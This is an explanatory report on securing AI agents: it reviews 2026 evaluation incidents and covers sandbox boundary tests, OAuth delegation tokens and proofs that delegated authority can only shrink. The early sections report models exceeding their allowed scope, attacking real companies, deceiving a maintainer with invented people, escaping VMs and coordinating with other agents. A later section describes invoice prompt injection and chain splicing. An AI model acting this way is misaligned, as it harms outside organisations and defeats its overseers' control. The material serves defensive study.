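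All three happened in capture-the-flag challenges, where the model plays an attacker on a fictional network and must find secret information on another machine. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. They were part of an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. It doesn't explain how the misunderstanding arose, but says neither company knew about the open connection until the review. Anthropic had also switched off its classifiers, the separate programs that block misuse in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

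The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with a matching name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.
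- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company had no connection to the challenge, and stopped.

The newest model was the only one that stopped, which Anthropic sees as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from this pattern, since each model faced a different scenario with different clues that the target was real, and the four Opus runs all used the same scenario.

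Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which Claude misuses an open connection would have to be calculated from only the runs that had one, and the post doesn't give that number.

The delay in detection is also worrying. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, so the evidence had been in its transcripts for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the incidents either.

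Nearly all of this comes from the company's own account. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, commends Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing reports but says outsiders can't fully verify the timeline or know whether anything is missing. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

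Other developers had similar cases. Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked an outside target. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) mentions that Google's Gemini made milder attacks on websites.

### What Anthropic changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model is disposed to do). It revised this view a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which still attributes the incidents to operational security but adds two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

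On the operational side, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Once that was wrong, nothing else stood in the way. It has since built a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

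- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs begin, the model itself tries to find a way out, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Evaluators confirm that the challenge can be solved.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches each run and ends it if the agent goes outside.

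Anthropic also asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but a claim that the agent has no internet access would be false and would give the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise, as Claude did.

Anthropic tested whether cheating in training could have contributed to the models' recklessness. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that a model could cheat on, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. This model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour,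 but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that it may have contributed.

### Ten runs out of 122 at the UK institute

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers to see the full extent of what the models could do. It set seven models a capture-the-flag challenge on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total.

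In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Most were part of one sustained attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

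The share of runs with unsanctioned actions is 10/122, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the uncertainty is large. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n trials, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p̂ = 0.082 and n = 122 this is (0.0977 ± 0.0512)/1.0315, or about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI also gives enough detail to split the result by model:

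| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. If it had run every model equally often, the same per-model rates would have given an overall figure of about 3.4%.

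The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so some of the ten runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one did.

The 8.2% figure is not the rate at which deployed products misbehave. Public versions of these models run with their classifiers on, and few customers ask an agent to break into a network. AISI also counted runs from a single evaluation, which it examined because its security staff had already noticed suspicious traffic. An evaluation chosen for that reason will show a higher rate than a typical one.

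The task itself was part of the reason agents went outside the scope. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents went outside the scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The agents' instructions also had a gap. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 actions, notes that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But according to AISI, nobody had specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. Earlier models had not seemed to need those instructions.

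The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's existing general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

### A scope test with nothing real to attack

AISI's next test simulated the internet as well, so it posed no danger to outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute applied lessons from earlier incidents to test Astra before release, again with classifiers off. A supply chain attack tampers with software that others will install. Astra completed one on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

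AISI then changed the instructions to limit the scope to a named set of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. If other models behave like Astra, the gap in the July instructions probably wasn't the only reason for what happened then. Stating the scope clearly is useful, but it doesn't enforce the limit.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Companies that run agents unattended may well use similar replies to keep work moving, but an automated reply that refuses permission by default is safer.

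Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, so these rates have no confidence intervals. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation, which could raise or lower the rate. The model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done at Irregular, or act more carefully if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

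### What a boundary test should check

Both organisations believed something about their test environments that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic thought its tests were offline, and AISI thought that agents with internet access would use it only to fetch tools. A boundary test replaces such beliefs with observations. For the insurer's sandbox, it would cover five things:

1. What the agent can actually reach. From inside the sandbox, the tester tries to connect to a list of places that should be unreachable, including the real bank and the live customer database, and confirms that every attempt fails. A network diagram or a supplier's assurance is no substitute.
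2. Every service the sandbox permits. The tester lists each allowed connection and works out what it can pass on and to whom. In the Hugging Face incident, as Green recounts, OpenAI's agents got out through the only outside connection they had.
3. Credentials. The tester finds every password and key that the agent could read or use, and confirms that none works outside the test. One key copied from the live payment service would turn a rehearsal into a payment.
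4. What the agent's instructions say. Someone compares the prompt with the environment line by line. Every factual statement should be true, and every limit should also appear as an instruction.
5. What the agent does when it can't finish. The tester removes a customer's file or takes the payment service offline and records whether the agent stops and reports the problem or looks for another way to pay.

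The first check has to be repeated, because configurations drift and people make mistakes. By December 2026 AISI was running its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, without internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error still gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Nothing outside was at risk this time, but the error changed what the test measured, because the models started from a better position than the designers had planned. The insurer should therefore test the barriers between its three agents as well as the outer barrier.

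The second check covers systems outside the sandbox. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in a commentary for SC Media that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His company studied seven cases in which a restricted coding agent got around its limits because trusted software outside the sandbox acted on the agent's output. If the insurer's test agents write their reports to a folder that a live program also reads, the test should include that program.

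It is safest to give the agent no credentials. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends supplying secrets without ever sharing them with the agent. Willison (2026) describes products that give the agent a meaningless placeholder string. A program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key only in requests to an approved destination.

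The fifth check uses a task that the tester has deliberately blocked, which is a useful probe in a sandbox that has already passed the first three checks. This seems to contradict Anthropic's advice to confirm that every challenge can be solved, but the danger comes from tasks that nobody knows are unsolvable.

These checks support claims of different strengths. If the network rejects every connection except those on a short list, the insurer can state exactly what the agent can reach, as long as the configuration stays the same and the isolating software has no faults. The insurer measures how an agent reacts to a blocked task by counting runs, so even if none show misbehavior, the result is only an upper bound on how often it happens.

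TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a public scheme that grades how strongly each layer of a sandbox, such as the network or the file system, enforces its limits, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means that the program in the sandbox can ignore it. At 2, software enforces the limit but an operator could change the settings, and at 3, the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly. A score of 4 means that the limit is built into the structure of the system. A sentence in a prompt saying that there is no internet access would score 0.

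A boundary test should also check whether anyone notices a violation. The insurer could have a test agent make a harmless but forbidden request and time how long someone takes to stop the run. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months and AISI's for up to three days, so the insurer should give little weight to an untested alarm.

### Is a better sandbox enough?

Security specialists disagree on what to conclude about sandboxes from the summer's incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his post on the question as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

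Some commentators see ordinary engineering failures. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have managed the same kind of escape and intrusion with the right harness. Ptacek thinks people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are better than they are. The TechRadar article, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, similarly argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Other vendors have made similar arguments, so some of this advice comes from people with products to sell.

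The test incidents at Anthropic and AISI fit this view well. Someone at Anthropic or Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened one on purpose. No agent broke out of containment in either case. Verified isolation would have kept all of those agents away from real organisations, whatever they were inclined to do.

Others doubt that the usual isolation still holds. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment in which a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 escaped from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and is commonly used as a sandbox. It escaped often enough to remove the experimenter's doubts. The experimenter concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine offers too many places to attack, and that even running one with a display adds more. This is evidence against off-the-shelf virtual machines in their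 standard form. An engineer could reply that the answer is a stripped-down, stronger sandbox, and Anthropic has moved its riskiest tests to more robust isolation.

How long such a reply will work depends on how fast the models improve. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats, including that no security team was defending the network and that one standard protection was off. The test also measured movement within a network, not escape from a sandbox. Even so, a sandbox that contained an older model needs to be tested again with newer ones.

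A deeper objection is that a useful agent always needs some connection. A payment agent, for example, can't pay anyone if it is completely sealed off. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. It believes that failures have become less likely but that the damage one could do keeps growing, so it treats the engineering problem as how to cap that damage.

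Each permitted connection can also carry instructions. In a passage Willison quotes, Green points out that OpenAI's agents, though in separate sandboxes, influenced one another through a shared store of software packages. He argues that workplace agents could influence one another through email, Slack and shared documents, and that a malicious instruction could spread between them like a computer worm.

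The engineering side explains the incidents at Anthropic and AISI better, but its explanation doesn't apply to agents doing real work. A test environment rarely needs outside connections, so its owner can close it and check that it is closed. The insurer's payment agent needs the payment service every day, and its most harmful action, paying the wrong person, uses the same connection it needs for its job.

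The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what it may do there. Karliner's example in SC Media, which is close to the insurer's business, is an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read the records and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details or issuing a payment should need separate authorisation, even if the agent has concluded that doing so would fix the discrepancy.

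## Passing permission from agent to agent with access tokens

The main threat to the insurer's second claim, that authority survives delegation intact, is the confused deputy. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, in an article about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing records file in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

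The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was, so no access rule failed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write.

The insurer would have the same problem if its payment agent had a standing right to pay up to $2,000 on any open case. Suppose the plumber's invoice for case 4471 contains a hidden request for $1,900 on case 5012, which an accomplice has opened. The intake agent treats the request as an instruction and passes it on. The payment service confirms that the payment agent may pay that much on an open case, and the money goes to the account on the accomplice's file without breaking any limit the claims manager set.

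One remedy is to remove the standing right and require each request to include its own permission. To request a payment, the intake agent would have to supply a permission for that case, and the run handling case 4471 would hold one for case 4471 only. Access tokens are the usual way to do this.

### What an access token contains

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. You use it, for example, when you approve a calendar app's request to read your email. An authorization server issues an access token, a short piece of data that the program attaches to each request, and the service checks the token before it acts.

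Many tokens are signed records in a format called JSON Web Token. The server computes the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. OAuth documents call the entries in this record "claims", but "fields" is less confusing at an insurer. Four of them matter here:

- The subject is the person on whose behalf the program makes the request.
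- The audience is the service that should accept the token.
- The scope is a list of permitted actions, written as short strings such as `pay:4471`.
- The expiry time is when the token stops working.

A token's audience stops a service that receives the token from reusing it with another service. If the audience is the payment agent, the customer database should refuse the token, even if its scope would allow the request.

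A scope is only text, so the insurer has to program its authorization server to treat `pay:4471` as part of the broader permission `pay`. An ordinary token also works for whoever holds it, so a short lifetime is safer.

### One payment over three hops

RFC 8693, an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines token exchange, in which a program sends the authorization server a token it already has and requests a different one. The request contains a subject token, which represents the person the program is working for, and can also contain an actor token, which identifies the program. If the server approves, it signs a new token with an `act` (actor) field that identifies the program.

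For case 4471, the three hops would work like this:

1. The claims manager assigns the customer's submission to the intake agent, and the claims software sends the agent a token covering everything the case may need.
2. The intake agent sends that token and its own credential to the authorization server, and asks for a token it can present to the payment agent. It requests only the permissions to check earlier payments on the case and to make a new one.
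3. The payment agent looks in its own ledger and finds no earlier payment. It exchanges the token it received for one that the payment service will accept, and keeps only the permission to pay.

| Hop | Subject | `act` field | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager to intake agent | claims manager | none | intake agent | `edit-case:4471` `read-policy:4471` `check-payments:4471` `pay:4471` |
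| Intake agent to payment agent | claims manager | intake agent | payment agent | `check-payments:4471` `pay:4471` |
| Payment agent to payment service | claims manager | payment agent, with intake agent nested inside | payment service | `pay:4471` |

The main fields of the last token look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "claims-manager",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay:4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
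    "act": { "sub": "intake-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` entry identifies the program acting now, and each entry nested inside it identifies an earlier one. The subject stays the same. The payment service checks the signature, expiry time, audience, scope and current actor. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are "informational only", so the service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow the request.

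The accomplice's request now fails at the second hop because the intake agent has no token for case 5012, and a server that does not allow a scope to be widened will not issue `pay:5012`.

As with CaMeL, a false amount on the right case could still get through, because every token in the chain would be genuine. The insurer could write an amount into the scope, but that amount would still come from the intake agent's reading of the invoice.

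### What an auditor can reconstruct

Forwarding the manager's token unchanged is much simpler. The intake agent passes it to the payment agent, which presents it to the payment service. For this to work, all three have to accept the same audience, and the scope has to include everything any of them needs. The payment agent could therefore edit the case file, which it has no reason to do, and a leak from any of the three would expose all the token's permissions.

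Months later, an auditor looks at the token behind one bank transfer:

| What the auditor wants to know | One token forwarded | Token exchanged at each hop |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the payment on behalf of? | claims manager | claims manager |
| Which program asked for it? | unknown | payment agent |
| Which agents handled the request earlier? | unknown | intake agent, if the server recorded it correctly |
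| What did the token allow? | everything the case might need | paying on case 4471 |
| What could the earlier agents do? | the same | unknown without the server's log |
| Why did the agents ask for the payment? | unknown | unknown |

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, describes the same gap when agents use an employee's credentials. The log may show that the employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent opened it, or whether the agent took an unexpected route. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed people oversharing their credentials with agents among the problems it saw in real use, in a post in August 2026.

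An auditor could recover some of the missing path by matching timestamps in the two agents' own logs. This gets difficult when the agents handle several cases at once, and the agents may have been able to change those logs. For the last row of the table, the auditor needs the traces, especially the text the intake agent read before it requested the payment.

### What the nested record does not prove

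*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in the nested `act` field when agents delegate to one another.

One weakness is that the token lists the actors but not the limits that applied at each hop. Suppose a faulty server had given the intake agent only `check-payments:4471` and then issued `pay:4471` to the payment agent. The last token would look exactly like the one above, so the payment service could not detect that the server had widened the permission.

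Another problem is that the authorization server alone writes the whole history. It signs the finished token, but nobody signs the individual steps. The intake agent could therefore later deny that it handed the work to the payment agent, or the server could record a handover that never happened.

OAuth still has no standard way to pause a token exchange and ask a person to approve it, so an agent could hand work to another agent that the claims manager has never heard of.

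Software developers also disagree about how much history a server must keep. Binula, who was implementing RFC 8693, asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list whether servers must preserve the full history even when the same actor appears several times. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the delegation path. An `act` field may therefore be incomplete only because of how developers implemented the server.

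### The chain-splicing objection

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya raised a more serious objection on the same mailing list. An attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues that a compromised agent could combine genuine tokens from different delegation chains into a history that never happened. The resulting token would still have a valid signature, because the server signs only the finished token.

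At the insurer, an auditor could then attribute a payment to the wrong manager or agent. In one of the write-up's hypothetical cases, an agent that should see only radiology images appears to have permission to read a cancer doctor's patient records.

RFC 8693 already tells services not to base access decisions on earlier actors. Chhaya argues that people will still use the history to audit who authorised an action or to check whether a human took part, and that a false audit trail is a security failure even if it never leads to unauthorised access. This seems right for assurance, where the purpose of the record is to reconstruct the chain. Chhaya also rejects the objection that everyone has to trust the authorization server, because the server in this scenario works correctly and only one agent is compromised.

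A better reply is that a compromised agent that brings another agent into a job has, in a sense, delegated the job to it, so the names in the history may be accurate. The server was at fault for allowing a handover that no authorised person had approved. A stricter server could refuse the handover without any change to the token format, but RFC 8693 doesn't require servers to be that strict, so this reply only narrows the objection.

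Chhaya rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the history, but the evidence for it is thin. Chhaya inferred it from the text of the standard and reports no test on a running server. The "independent validation" came from Claude and Gemini, AI tools that had also helped with the research. Chhaya asked the working group to check the finding.

The write-up suggests several defences. A token can list who may act for its subject, using the `may_act` field, which RFC 8693 already defines. Servers can check that each step's audience matches the next step's subject, or keep their own ledger of handovers and compare incoming histories with it. In a reply on the list, Ayesha asked whether the `may_act` and audience checks are both necessary. According to the write-up, `may_act` doesn't fully prevent splicing if the permitted agent is compromised. For the insurer, the ledger is probably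 the most useful of these defences because the agents don't carry it and can't edit it.

### A signed record for every hop

The June 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues, engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, addresses the same weakness by adding a second history to the token. This is a list called `delegation_chain`, with one record for each handover from one agent to another and the most recent first. In the insurer's case, the record of the intake agent's handover would contain:

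- the identities of the intake agent and the payment agent
- the time of the handover
- optionally, the scope or a more detailed policy, and a summary in plain language
- a reference to the claims manager's original authorisation, where the insurer keeps such evidence
- the authorization server's signature, which is compulsory
- the intake agent's signature, which the draft recommends but doesn't require

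Both signatures cover the same fields. If the intake agent signs, a compromised server alone can't invent the handover, and the intake agent can't plausibly deny it. A signature doesn't show that the handover was wise, because a hijacked intake agent would sign a bad request as readily as a good one.

Before it issues the payment agent's token, the server must confirm that the intake agent's token is valid and unrevoked, and that it permits delegation. The new token's scope must be no broader than the old one's. The server must also confirm that the payment agent is genuine and active, and reject requests that are too old, with a recommended tolerance of five minutes. It may also limit the number of hops.

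The protection depends heavily on the draft's optional parts. In the minimal version, agents don't sign, and the narrowing appears only in the scope of each successive token. The last token then doesn't show what the earlier agents were allowed to do, which is one of the gaps the draft is meant to close. Even when agents sign, their signatures cover the reference to the original authorisation only if that reference is present. An insurer that wants to tie every record to one case should make the scope, the reference and the agents' signatures compulsory.

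Comparing detailed policies is harder than comparing scopes. In one of the draft's examples, an agent delegates a policy that allows only the action `cart_op`, and the receiving agent then delegates a policy that allows `inventory_check` on item 123. Read literally, the second policy permits something the first did not, which the draft forbids. The example is probably shorthand, but the draft leaves the method of comparison to implementers, and a server that compared policies carelessly would accept this kind of expansion. Signed records alone can't prove that authority only shrinks, or that the task keeps its meaning, as agents pass it on.

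The draft also lets the server pause and ask a person to approve a handover. It recommends this for an agent the person hasn't authorised before, for a handover to another organisation, and for high-risk operations such as financial transactions. For the insurer, that could mean asking the claims manager about every payment. In Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, warns of "consent exhaustion". A manager who sees hundreds of requests a day may well stop reading them. The draft lets the server skip the question when the person has given a standing authorisation, so the insurer might use one for routine payments and ask the manager only about unusual ones.

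This version of the draft covers only chains that run in a single line. The insurer's payment depends on both the intake agent's request and the records agent's answer that the policy covers burst pipes. If the payment agent needed proof of both, two paths would meet at that agent, and the draft leaves such cases to future extensions.

The draft is not yet a standard, although its cover page gives "Standards Track" as the status Liu and colleagues intend for it. In July 2026 the IETF's document tracker listed it as an individual draft, version 00, with no publication stream, which means the OAuth working group had not adopted it. Drafts last at most six months, and this version expires on 8 December 2026.

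Nine days later, Prasad and colleagues published a competing draft that offers six formats instead of one. The formats differ in how much of the path the token discloses and in whether the steps in that path can be verified or are only declared. A company that doesn't want a business partner to see its internal agents may prefer this approach, but two companies that choose different formats may be unable to read each other's chains.

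Work on carrying identity between organisations is further along. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, set a deadline of 11 May for final comments on a proposed standard (*Last Call*, 2026). Liu and colleagues use the proposed standard's method to move tokens between organisations, and add their own record of who delegated what.

### NIST's ten design tenets

These standards are still developing, but NIST has set out what agent identity systems should achieve. Its blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) gives ten tenets.

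According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles give each agent its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are high. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter should record its actions.

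Forwarding the manager's token would fail most of these requirements. Exchanging tokens meets many of them, but the `act` field is not a tamper-evident log.

NIST holds that no single control stops a confused deputy, and that it takes four in combination. In the insurer's system they would be:

- Delegation: the token shows that the payment agent is acting for the claims manager.
- Least privilege: the token covers case 4471 and nothing else.
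- Policy separation: the $2,000 limit is in the payment service, where no invoice can rewrite it.
- Deterministic access decisions: ordinary software approves or refuses each request by fixed rules.

NIST admits that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Galluzzo told a conference that NIST began by asking for comments because standards are normally much more mature by the time it starts this kind of project. It received about 650 responses, many with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed on whether to extend existing standards or replace them, but a majority favored extending them.

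The tenets guide designers but don't include criteria for passing or failing a system. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example systems. An insurer that wants to deploy agents before then will have to turn the tenets into tests itself.

### Six tests for a token chain

The first five tests below check ordinary software, so they can support an exact claim if the code shows that the same rule covers every request. The insurer should run all six in its sandbox and repeat them whenever someone changes the server, a scope or an agent.

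1. **Widened scope.** The tester takes the payment agent's token, which allows checking and paying on case 4471, and asks to exchange it for one that allows `edit-case:4471`. A second request asks for `pay:5012`. The server should refuse both. If the insurer uses detailed policies, the tester should also try pairs that look related but where the new policy permits something the old one didn't.

2. **Wrong audience.** The tester presents the payment agent's token directly to the payment service, and the payment service's token to the customer database. Each should refuse, even where the scope would have allowed the request. The tester repeats this with every service that accepts tokens, because one that skips the check is enough to let an agent reuse a token.

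3. **Missing hop.** After a normal payment, the tester checks that the last token lists both agents in the right order. The tester then requests an exchange without an actor token. RFC 8693 makes that token optional, so a server can follow the standard and still leave the agent out of the record. The insurer should require it for every agent. Another run has the same agent handle the request twice, to see whether the history shows both visits.

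4. **Expired or revoked parent.** The tester revokes the claims manager's token and immediately tries to exchange it, which should fail. The tester must also measure how long tokens derived from it keep working, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time won't know about the revocation. Suppose tokens last ten minutes and the server checks only the token in front of it. The intake agent obtains a token just before the revocation, and the payment agent exchanges it just before it expires. The payment could then go through almost 20 minutes after the manager withdrew permission, and every extra hop would add up to ten more. Giving each new token an expiry time no later than its parent's stops the delay from growing, and checking the original authorisation at every exchange shortens it further.

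5. **Excessive depth.** The insurer's payment chain contains two agents. The tester adds a third and asks for another exchange, which the server should refuse. The Delegation Chain draft makes such a limit optional, and Chhaya suggests three to five levels. The insurer has no reason to allow more than its process needs, since each extra agent is another program that someone could hijack.

6. **A log that nobody can rebuild.** The tester gives the logs and the details of one bank transfer to someone who didn't build the system. That person has to write down who authorised the payment, which agents handled it, when, for what task and with what limits at each hop, and the tester compares the answer with what actually happened. At least one of the payments should overlap in time with another, and at least one should come with an agent's own log missing. If the examiner can't say what the intake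 agent was allowed to do, the insurer can't show that the chain has integrity, even if the payment itself was correct.

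## Proofs that delegated authority can only shrink

Signed records can show an auditor who passed permission to whom, but not whether each permission was narrower than the one before. Several papers from 2026 define authority using sets and numbers, so that narrowing can be calculated, and prove that no step in the delegation chain can widen it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) provides a proof, a working program and a set of tests.

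The idea of passing on only part of one's authority is much older than language models. Muruaga credits Mark Miller's 2006 thesis with formalising it and adds budgets and rules about combinations of actions.

### A model of authority

In Muruaga's model, an agent's scope S has four parts:

- R, the resources it may use, such as a case file
- A, the types of action it may take, such as reading or paying
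- D, the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential
- X, the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session

When one agent delegates to another, a gateway between the agents and their tools combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope that the receiving agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiving agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. The agents have no part in this calculation, so an invoice that persuades an agent can't change the result.

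Each session also has a budget, which includes a ceiling on total potential damage. Before deployment, the organisation gives every resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Muruaga's default formula gives 40% of the weight to the number of people and systems that misuse would affect, 40% to how hard the effects would be to undo, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. By this formula, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. The gateway deducts from the budget before each action.

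The reachable damage at position i in the chain, which Muruaga calls the maximal blast radius, is the set of resources that are in scope and still fit the budget:

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β(i) − c(i)}

Here β(i) is the ceiling at that position and c(i) is what the chain has already consumed.

### Why the reachable damage cannot grow

The theorem is that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i−1) at every hop. An agent can never reach a resource that was out of reach for the agent that delegated to it. The proof is short:

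1. R(i) is the intersection of R(i−1) with another set, so it contains nothing new.
2. The ceiling can't rise from one hop to the next, and each agent inherits the consumption so far, which can't fall. The remaining budget therefore can't grow.
3. A resource that fits a smaller remaining budget also fits a larger one. Everything within reach at position i was therefore within reach at position i−1.

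In case 4471, the scores might be 0.10 for the case file, 0.05 each for the policy record and the payment ledger, 0.18 for a bank transfer, and 0.60 for changing the customer's account details. These scores are invented for illustration. The ceiling starts at 1 and falls by 30% at each hop, which is Muruaga's default.

| Position | Its role allows | In scope | Ceiling | Consumed on arrival | Left |
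|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | all five resources | all five | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Intake agent | case file, policy record, ledger, transfer, mailing list | case file, policy record, ledger, transfer | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Payment agent | ledger, transfer, account details | ledger, transfer | 0.490 | 0.10 | 0.390 |
| Payment service | transfer | transfer | 0.343 | 0.15 | 0.193 |

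The intake agent's role includes a marketing mailing list, but the manager didn't grant access to it for this session. The payment agent's role includes changing account details, but the intake agent had no such authority to pass on. Someone who hijacked the payment agent could therefore read the ledger and make a transfer, but couldn't first replace the customer's bank account with their own.

The transfer barely fits the budget. If the intake agent had also opened the policy record, only 0.143 would be left and the gateway would refuse a legitimate payment. The theorem would still hold, because it limits what agents can reach but doesn't guarantee that they can finish the job.

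The proof assumes that scopes narrow along the chain, that every agent inherits the consumption so far, and that each resource keeps the same score throughout. It also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the gateway or forge its signatures. It does not require the scores to be sensible, so the theorem would still hold if an insurer gave bank transfers a score of 0.01, but the insurer would have much less protection.

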